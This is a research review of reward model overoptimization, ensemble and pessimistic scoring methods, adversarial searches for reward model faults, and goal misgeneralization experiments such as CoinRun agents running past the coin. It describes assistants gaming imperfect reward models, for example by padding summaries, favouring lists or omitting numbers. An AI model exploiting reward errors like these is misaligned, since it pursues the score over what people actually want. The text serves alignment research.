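A rare error can leave a reward model's average calibration on a fixed test set almost unchanged and still determine how an assistant behaves. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 so badly that this answer scores higher than any ordinary one. If a developer generates a set of answers to a prompt and uses the one with the highest score, the chance of choosing an overrated answer rises with the number generated, from 1% with ten answers to 63% with 1,000.

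Best-of-n sampling chooses the answer that the reward model scores highest out of n. Reinforcement learning, the other common method, changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Both methods produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the difference is usually much larger with reinforcement learning. The optimization therefore causes a distribution shift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

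### When more optimization makes answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used most of these to train other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against one of these models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

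The answers improved at first and then got worse, while the score they were optimizing went on rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the new assistant and the original. To compute it, one takes the new assistant's answers, works out how many times more probable each has become, and averages the logarithms. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

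R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was d(a − b·log d). Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger assistant reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

Ordinary random error in the scores would not explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then raising the score by 1 raises the quality on average by

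Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the noise in the score varies as much as real quality does, each one-point gain in score brings an average gain of half a point in quality. Average quality then improves by less than the score, but it never falls. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise had a different distribution from the one assumed here or the reward models were also making systematic errors.

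The useful amount of optimization depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ measures how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, optimizing harder no longer raises the limit. Extra data raises it slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 38% if p = 1 and by about 80% if p = 0.01. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in results. The proof assumes that whoever selects the pairs uses no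 information about their quality, so the limit does not apply to a learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers.

### Cautious ways to combine scores

An answer that exploits a mistake in one reward model often gets a low score from others, so developers hope an ensemble will be harder to exploit. They can combine its scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple k of the standard deviation. The last two are forms of conservatism. The scores must be on a common scale, because each model's zero point for a prompt is arbitrary.

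The table gives an invented example with three reward models and k = 1.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| B: overrated by one model | 7, 0, 0 | 2.3 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| C: overrated by all three | 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

A developer choosing between A and B will pick B if they rely on the first model alone. They will also pick B if they use the mean, because one very high score outweighs two accurate ones. They will pick A under either of the cautious rules.

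If the choice is between A and C, every rule picks C. Increasing k doesn't help, because the models disagree about C exactly as much as about A, so any penalty lowers both scores equally. Whether conservatism works therefore depends on how many of the errors that optimization finds are like B rather than C.

### Large gains with synthetic labels

The first experiments were encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In one version, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels at random to approximate how often human raters disagree. The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds.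 The penalty for disagreement was a multiple of the variance in their scores.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty led to no overoptimization, and the mean led to it only with noisy labels.

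Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious scores reduced it, but Coste and colleagues eliminated it only by also adding a small penalty for KL divergence, which did not notably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, and a penalty that large considerably limited the assistant's real improvement.

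With noisy labels, the variance across the ensemble rose about 2.5-fold during training when the assistant optimized the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the assistant had evidently moved towards answers like B.

This is good evidence that conservatism works against errors that differ between ensemble members. However, the setup may have made such errors unusually common, because labels reversed at random don't favour any particular type of answer. Human raters often err in a consistent direction, such as by preferring the longer of two answers, and every model that learns from them can pick up the same bias.

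### Smaller gains with human data

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human judgements in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also tested an idea that Gleave and Irving had suggested but not tried, that ensembles fail because their members share a pretrained model. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and which texts they saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on human judgements, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

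The experiments compared single reward models with two types of five-member ensemble on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a source document. The members of a pretraining ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while those of a fine-tuning ensemble came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

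The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones judged Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between models. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often, and they also tended to overrate each other's choices. Models from other runs gave those choices significantly lower scores, and the gap did not disappear as the models got larger. These results support Gleave and Irving's explanation, although the experiments tested optimization against reward models, not the selection of questions.

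The benefit of an ensemble was real but modest. The researchers measured how often a summary chosen by best-of-n sampling was better than one from the original assistant, according to a still larger reward model. With the largest reward models and the mean score, the results were:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% |
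| Pretraining ensemble | 90% |

The pretraining ensemble thus removed about a third of the cases in which a single model's choice failed to win. Cautious scoring contributed little. Taking the mean of the members' scores usually worked as well as any other rule, or nearly so, and taking the minimum was worse overall. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. In this experiment, developers would have gained more from using more varied members than from using a more pessimistic formula.

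Overoptimization returned under reinforcement learning, with the larger reward model's scores falling while the optimized reward kept rising. This was most noticeable with single models, occurred in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, and was rare with pretraining ensembles. The larger model was trained on the same human data as the models it was used to judge, so it might have shared their errors. The researchers therefore also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare the answers. Its comparisons also favored ensembles, but they showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores had.

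They then looked for specific ways in which the optimized assistants had changed, and found five that the pretraining ensembles did not prevent:

- About half of the helpful assistant's answers came to be in list format. In the human data, the figure was about 8% for preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries that people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.
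- The amount of text that these summaries copied from the original post also doubled. The human data contained only a slight preference for copying.
- Summaries optimized for factual consistency became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague statement is less likely to contradict the source.

These are errors of type C. Optimizing against three of the five ensemble members separately led to the same list-format habit as optimizing against the whole ensemble. A system that asks a human only when its reward models disagree would probably not have asked whether people wanted half their answers as lists.

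### Why the members fail together

According to *Helping or Herding?*, ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move the assistant toward outputs on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

A simple case shows how this can happen even when disagreement grows with distance. Suppose the summaries in the training data have between 20 and 30 words and people slightly prefer the longer ones. Three reward models learn to give 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 points per word. They score a 30-word summary at 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3, and a 60-word summary at 5.4, 6.0 and 6.6. The standard deviation doubles, from 0.24 to 0.49, but so does the mean. The longer summary still scores higher unless k is above 12, in which case the shortest possible summary scores highest. No value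 of k makes the assistant stop at 30 words, because none of the models represents the possibility that people dislike very long summaries.

The researchers connect the disagreements between their models to underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models can behave very differently in use. The paper reports this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, where changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed changed how models did on specially designed tests.

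D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data that favours a shortcut. In one study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the marks helped predict the labels, every network trained on those photographs would probably use them. When the problem is underspecification, identically trained networks can have different defects.

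An ensemble can reveal the second problem but not the first. The longer summaries resemble the ink marks because length slightly predicted human preferences. The lists are harder to explain because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The models may have acquired their preference for lists from something all five pretraining runs shared, such as the network's design or the pretraining texts.

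MIRI's inductive ambiguity fits the definition of underspecification, but retraining with different random seeds finds only the rules that the training procedure tends to find, so all ten tank classifiers could learn brightness. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check how a model behaves on specially designed inputs. However, someone has to think of the right test, and Soares worried that nobody would think of animatronics.

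### Shared errors cannot be found from the scores

No calculation on the same scores can solve this problem without outside information or further assumptions. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) write each reward model's score as the true quality of the answer plus that model's error. Adding any amount h to the quality and subtracting h from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 for answer C therefore fit both a quality of 5 with small errors and a quality of 0 with an error of about 5 in every model, and the models disagree by the same amount in both cases.

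They also give a formula for how much a larger ensemble helps. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. However many models a developer adds, the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

Other theoretical work is more favourable to averaging. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the rate at which reward hacking declines as a developer averages more reward models, for example from repeated training runs. But averaging reduces only the errors that vary between runs, so if every run overrates answers formatted as lists, the average will too.

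The outside information could come from human judgements of the optimized answers, or from an exact check where one exists, as in some mathematics. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in such a check looks just like an error shared by all the models. Researchers can correct for this by adding a second check whose errors are independent of the first. Afrin and Shihab would therefore prefer two very different sources, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, to two similar language models.

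A system that learns human values must therefore sometimes ask people to judge answers on which the ensemble already agrees. In simulated worlds, Reddy and colleagues did this by searching for high predicted reward, and Christiano and colleagues did it by collecting labels throughout training. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels beforehand and then kept the reward models fixed. They leave open whether ensembles would help as much if people kept supplying new judgements.

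### One formula for pessimism

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the rules Coste and colleagues tested are versions of a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution of possible rewards for an answer with a worse one, at a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The lowest value the adversary can achieve, with the cost included, is

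−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the reward model's distribution for r. When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change anything and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the distribution is normal, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with a particular weight.

With β = 1, answers A, B and C from the earlier table score about 2.0, 0.4 and 5.0. The formula correctly ranks A above B but wrongly ranks C above both. The variance penalty with the same β gives B a score of −3.1, lower than the score from any of the three models. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance penalty can be too large in this way when the scores are far from normally distributed. They still recommend it for small ensembles, which contain too little information to estimate anything more detailed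 than the variance. With five members, even the variance is uncertain by about 71%.

The paper names two prerequisites. The reward model must output a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, and that distribution must be calibrated, so that its spread tracks the true epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble meets the first requirement but may fail the second, as answer C shows. Calibration on a fixed set of comparisons isn't enough, because optimization moves toward answers outside that set. The paper suggests training on graded judgements, because ordinary training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. This could improve calibration on familiar answers, but it wouldn't make the ensemble's members disagree about an error they share. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

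Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, change the reward model instead of the formula. They train a network in which several copies of certain layers can specialize, then merge the copies into one ordinary reward model. In small tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, most versions of the merged model led to higher gold scores than four-member ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. The gold scores still declined after their peak. The copies all start from the same weights and learn from the same comparisons, so they could still share an error.

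### Searching for disagreement

Developers can also use optimization to find a reward model's mistakes before an assistant does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by Alexander Bukharin and colleagues, presents a method called Adv-RM, which trains a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker earns more for an answer if the target reward model scores it highly and a second reward model scores it low:

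r₁(answer) − λ·r₂(answer), with λ greater than 1.

It earns this only if the target rates the answer above the average for that prompt. The search thus looks for answers like B.

Adv-RM found serious faults in three reward models that were among the best on public benchmarks. One, with 27 billion parameters, gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Another gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, gave them to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they examined. Optimizing against the same reward models in the usual way, but for longer than was useful, produced such cases only about 20% of the time.

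The method then adds about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer and labeled as the rejected one, and retrains the reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. When Bukharin and colleagues trained assistants on human preference data, the repaired reward models allowed two to three times as many training steps before quality fell below its starting level. Most of this difference would not have been visible from RewardBench alone, where the repaired model's accuracy was 84.0% and the ordinary model's was 83.3%.

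The whole Adv-RM procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training, and using many more than 1,000 attack answers made the results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar to each other. Unlike MIRI's proposal, Adv-RM doesn't ask people which answers are good. It assumes that an answer is bad if the two models disagree about it so strongly. This was usually true of gibberish, but the same assumption would also teach a reward model to reject an unusual answer that people would have liked. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss answers that all the models overrate.

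*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses two language models as players in a Stackelberg game, where a Leader moves first and a Follower responds. The Leader answers a prompt. The Follower reads that answer and writes an alternative, trying to make an ensemble of five preference models disagree as much as possible about which is better. The Leader tries to write answers that make this difficult, so the Follower cannot rely on weaknesses peculiar to one fixed set of answers. The preference models were trained on separate sets of prompts, which should make them more varied than models that differ only in their seeds. Another language model supplied the correct labels.

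On ordinary held-out comparisons, disagreement within the ensemble predicted error moderately well. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons and on 40.6% of the tenth with the most disagreement. It was also wrong on 8% of the tenth with the least disagreement, and no rule based on disagreement would flag those errors.

Formenti and colleagues then set a threshold that flagged a tenth of the comparisons written by untrained players. Training the players raised the share of all comparisons that were both flagged and wrong from 4.4% to 9.6%, which makes the search more productive for anyone paying for each human label. But the ensemble's total error rate was lower on the trained players' comparisons, at 19.4% compared with 34.3%, so training had made the players better only at producing errors that the ensemble would flag. About half of the errors on the trained players' comparisons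 still fell below the threshold, compared with about seven in eight for the untrained players.

The game is closer to MIRI's proposal than Adv-RM is, because Formenti and colleagues intend for people to answer the flagged comparisons. They have not yet tested whether retraining on those answers makes the preference models harder to exploit. They also note that an ensemble's members may agree on a wrong preference, in which case the Follower earns nothing for finding it.

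## Experiments that build an ambiguity into the training data

The assistants' habit of writing lists became visible only after optimization, because nobody had known that the human data was ambiguous on this point. Other experiments create an ambiguity on purpose. The experimenter makes two features predict the label equally well throughout training, then introduces cases where they disagree, and checks which feature the system learned and whether it asked for clarification.

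### Why ensembles choose the easy feature

When several features fit the labels, neural networks tend to learn the simplest and ignore the others, which researchers call simplicity bias. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined this bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) examines whether an ensemble overcomes the bias, using artificial data in which each case is a list of numbers. In one data set, a single cut-off on one number separated the two classes imperfectly. Other numbers predicted the class more accurately, but only through a pattern of seven bands that alternated between the classes. Every network relied only on the cut-off. They all misclassified the same cases, so combining their answers did not help.

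In another data set, the useful numbers all had five-band patterns and were equally simple. Networks with different random starting weights relied on different numbers, and combining the networks improved accuracy.

Disagreement in an ensemble can therefore reveal an ambiguity between features that are about equally hard to learn. It would probably miss the ambiguity in the tank photographs, because brightness is much easier to learn than tank type.

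### Training a network to disagree with itself

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method that deliberately looks for the second feature. In the paper's example, every cow in a set of labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background. DivDis also uses a second set of unlabelled photographs, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass.

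DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own prediction. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p).

The three terms do different jobs:

- L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled photographs, so every head has to fit them.
- I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, and is zero if the answers are independent.
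- D(pᵢ ‖ p) is the KL divergence between the mix of labels that head i gives to the unlabelled photographs and an expected mix p, usually the one in the training data. It stops a head from calling everything a cow.

Suppose the unlabelled collection contains equal numbers of photographs of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. An animal head and a background head agree on half of them, and neither's label helps predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two background heads have a mutual information of 1 bit. So do a background head and a head that always gives the opposite label on these photographs, because both depend only on the background. This is why Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than maximum disagreement.

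Once the heads have diverged, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled photograph of a cow on sand could be enough to choose between the heads. MIRI wanted a learner to make this kind of query.

### How well it worked

Lee and colleagues altered several standard data sets so that an irrelevant feature predicted the label perfectly in training. For example, the Waterbirds set consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and they kept only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They usually used two heads and 16 labels. The table gives accuracy on the group that was classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

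| Label to learn | Feature that coincides with it in training | Guessing | Ordinary network | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 50% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 50% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| "Attractive" face | Smile | 50% | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "never" | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

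An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8% on the birds. Using labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. Most of DivDis's benefit therefore came from training its heads to differ.

With four labels, DivDis did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128. A single label was enough to identify the better head on composite pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. A person could also choose a head without labelling anything new, by looking at heat maps of one training picture. These showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, although both gave the same answer.

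### What the unlabelled pictures supply

The method mainly requires an unlabelled collection in which the features do not always occur together. For the tank problem, somebody would have to supply photographs that include Soviet tanks under cloud or American tanks in sunshine, but nobody would have to notice or label them.

This requirement partly answers Soares's question about which ambiguities plausibly matter. Lee and colleagues say that the unlabelled set can be seen as specifying which differences between hypotheses matter most. The system has no reason to generate a query about wind if wind never changes the heads' predictions on that set, but it also has no reason to generate one about animatronics if the set doesn't contain any.

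In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) independently tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT. They varied the share of unlabelled pictures on which the easy feature still gave the correct label. DivDis worked best at 50%, where the two features are independent. D-BAT trains its second network to contradict the first on every unlabelled picture, so it worked best at zero, where contradicting the easy feature was always right. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. As the share approached 100%, both methods fell to chance.

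A developer facing an unforeseen ambiguity cannot calculate this share, because doing so requires knowing both features. It could easily be close to 100%. If one in a thousand pictures of apparently happy people shows an animatronic, the easy rule "smiling figure" is right on 99.9% of them, and both methods fail when the share is that high.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of pretrained model. Replacing the best model with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no model was best on both data sets that Benoit and colleagues used for this comparison. Adding heads did not make up the difference. With the second-best model on Waterbirds, DivDis reached 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, even though the researchers always counted only the best head's accuracy.

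They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n new pictures with two possible labels, and a flexible enough network can produce any of them while still fitting the training data. One can choose 2n − 1 of these labellings so that each disagrees with every other on at least half the pictures and none is more accurate than guessing. Finding the right concept therefore depends on which features the network already tends to learn.

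Lee and colleagues found the same dependence with more than two features. They trained a network with four heads on grids of four small images, any of which predicted the label in training. The best head for handwritten digits was 99.4% accurate, but the best for house numbers was 75.1% accurate, for clothing 66.1%, and for photographs of objects 53.4%, barely above the 50% from guessing. Human values would probably be among the harder features to learn.

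### What pretraining adds

Pretraining can make the harder feature easier to find. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used the original Waterbirds data, in which 95% of training birds appear on the matching background. It gave a pretrained image model a small labelled set and repeatedly let the model request labels for the pictures it was least confident about.

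The model picked a disproportionate number of birds on the wrong background, though nobody had specified that backgrounds mattered. Its final average accuracy was 11 points higher than with random selection, and it needed only a fifth as many labels to match random selection's final accuracy. The gains were smaller on three more natural data sets. On product reviews by new reviewers, for example, the method raised accuracy by about one point and matched random selection with about three-quarters as many labels.

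Networks without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their questions, and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found a possible reason: a linear classifier could separate bird types and backgrounds much better in the pretrained model's internal representation. This complicates Gleave and Irving's explanation for their null result on summaries, because a shared pretrained model may make the members of an ensemble err together but can also supply the features needed to choose useful questions. The pictures that resolved the ambiguity were again already in the pool, so the model only had to select them.

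### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the goals "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour.

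The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can be more dangerous than incompetence because a skilled agent can cause very bad outcomes.

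The agents had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to pictures of the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases and kept going, although the critic gave its highest values just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right, and the critic to value the wall. Disagreement between the two would have revealed that something was wrong, but neither represented the intended goal.

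In another test, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits both a colour goal and a shape goal, so the choice is purely ambiguous, but the agent showed no sign of uncertainty.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to pursue them anywhere. Variety helped less in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within one corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Developers can add this variety only if they know which feature to vary.

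### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong has pursued a general solution called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. It is meant for "model splintering", in which the features or concepts a system relies on shift as the world changes.

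Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied an algorithm of this kind, called ACE, to the moved coin. Like DivDis, it looks for different hypotheses with the help of unlabelled data. The procedure had four steps:

1. An agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end, which gave examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with coins in random places, received no reward, and saved images from the first 50 time-steps of each.
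3. ACE compared these images with the earlier examples and produced two reward hypotheses, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
4. A person saw one image that scored highly under each hypothesis and chose the one with the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels on the chosen hypothesis.

The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels:

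| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses without asking | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

This closely resembles what MIRI proposed. The system produced two interpretations of its goal and asked a question that a person could answer at a glance. Even without an answer, the agent that averaged both interpretations did better than the standard agent.

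The evidence is limited, however. ACE is proprietary, and these figures come from its developer, Aligned AI. The study by Benoit and colleagues tests the shared idea of diversification but not ACE. The standard agent had no practice in the new levels, so some of ACE's advantage may come from extra training on them. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) lists solutions to the wider problem among the results a research programme should produce.

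### Asking a mentor about the coin

In 2024, CHAI tested whether an agent's uncertainty would make it ask for help in time. The researchers trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then placed it in levels where the coin had been moved. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, acted as a mentor and chose the first agent's next move whenever it asked for help.

The researchers tried five signals for when the agent should ask for help. Four were a low probability or a low raw score, for either the agent's most probable move or the move it selected. The fifth was high entropy over all possible moves. The researchers set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training and ran each test on 1,000 levels. The agent got the coin more often with each signal than it did alone, and the signals did not differ significantly.

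The requests mostly came too late. The agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. The signals measure doubt about the next move, and an agent that has learned to go right has no doubt about its next move beside a misplaced coin. It becomes unsure only when the wall blocks its way and the level doesn't end.

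The researchers next trained an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns what familiar inputs look like and gives a high score to anything far from them. It barely improved on the five signals when applied to the raw images, perhaps because a coin occupies so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation and prompted requests throughout the level, but these requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

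Asking at random moments worked as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than the five signals. Random requests probably helped because some came before the agent had passed the coin. The improvement from asking is therefore weak evidence that the agent could detect its own ambiguity.

To find out what a good rule could achieve, the researchers trained two rules directly on levels with moved coins, which a real developer could not do. The rule that used the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The rule that used the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% of the time when it was absent. It seems to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were, without detecting the coins themselves.

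CHAI's researchers concluded that the agent's internal state probably did not represent the coin. Going right was enough to earn the reward in training, so the agent had no need to distinguish coins from background. In the theorems on asking a mentor, the learner relies on a measure of distance that reflects what matters, which this agent's own representation could not have supplied.

### A wider test of asking for help

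*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. A novice agent mastered its training tasks and then faced different ones. At any step, it could hand control to an expert it had never worked with before, but it incurred a penalty for doing so.

No method of deciding when to ask was best in more than three environments. Asking at random at a suitable frequency beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Simple measures of confidence in the next move did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

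Danesh and colleagues then looked for the cause of the weak results. Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks usually helped very little. Training a more flexible rule on those tasks helped substantially in 10 of the 19 environments, so a threshold on one signal was often too crude. Among these trained rules, those using raw observations beat those using only the novice's internal signals in 15 environments. According to the paper, this suggests that an agent trained only to work alone does not acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

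The benchmark confirms that the signals were weak in more than one game, but it mostly covers a different kind of difficulty. Its version of CoinRun makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin. An agent in a harder level may have learned the right goal but lack the skill to reach it, and its confidence in the next move is a more reasonable signal of missing skill than of a mistaken goal.

### Searching for levels that separate two goals

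A training method can also search for cases where the goals call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze in which the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average. Training that stops at any agent within 0.01 of that average can therefore produce this mouse.

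Their alternative measures regret, which is the difference between the agent's expected score in a level and the best possible one. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent learns to go to the corner, the adversary chooses levels where the cheese is somewhere else. They prove that an agent within 0.01 of the minimum worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best score on any mix of the available levels, regardless of which wrong goal it could have learned. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

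This method improves on adding variety by hand because nobody has to name the wrong goal beforehand. But it needs levels that separate the two goals, and a correct reward in those levels. The adversary finds the misplaced cheese because the true reward exposes the agent's mistake. If the reward came from a model that gave a smiling animatronic the same score as a happy person, building animatronics would produce no regret, so the adversary would not be trained to seek out those cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods should treat the goal itself as uncertain in such rare cases.

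### Ambiguities that nobody planned

Lee and colleagues also tested an accidental ambiguity. In a collection of chest X-rays, many images of collapsed lungs also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat them. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, which doesn't help diagnose untreated patients. For patients without a drain, the probability that the network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one was 0.717 with ordinary training and 0.737 with DivDis.

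This gain is small compared with the 75 points on Waterbirds. The comparison is imperfect because the measures differ and because drains predict the disease only partly, so ordinary training still gets some evidence about the lung itself. Still, it suggests that the constructed tests overstate how much the method would help with an ambiguity found in ordinary data. Another natural test, on tissue images from a hospital that had contributed no training data, gave a more favourable result. DivDis classified tumours with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images.

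Constructed tests are good at showing which feature a system has learned. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tests language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on artificial text in which sentence structure is correlated with subject area. The test prompts include paraphrases and nonsense sentences. The pattern of answers indicates whether a model has learned the task, memorised the prompts, or linked a subject area to particular words or to a sentence structure. The test can distinguish these explanations because the experimenters listed them in advance.

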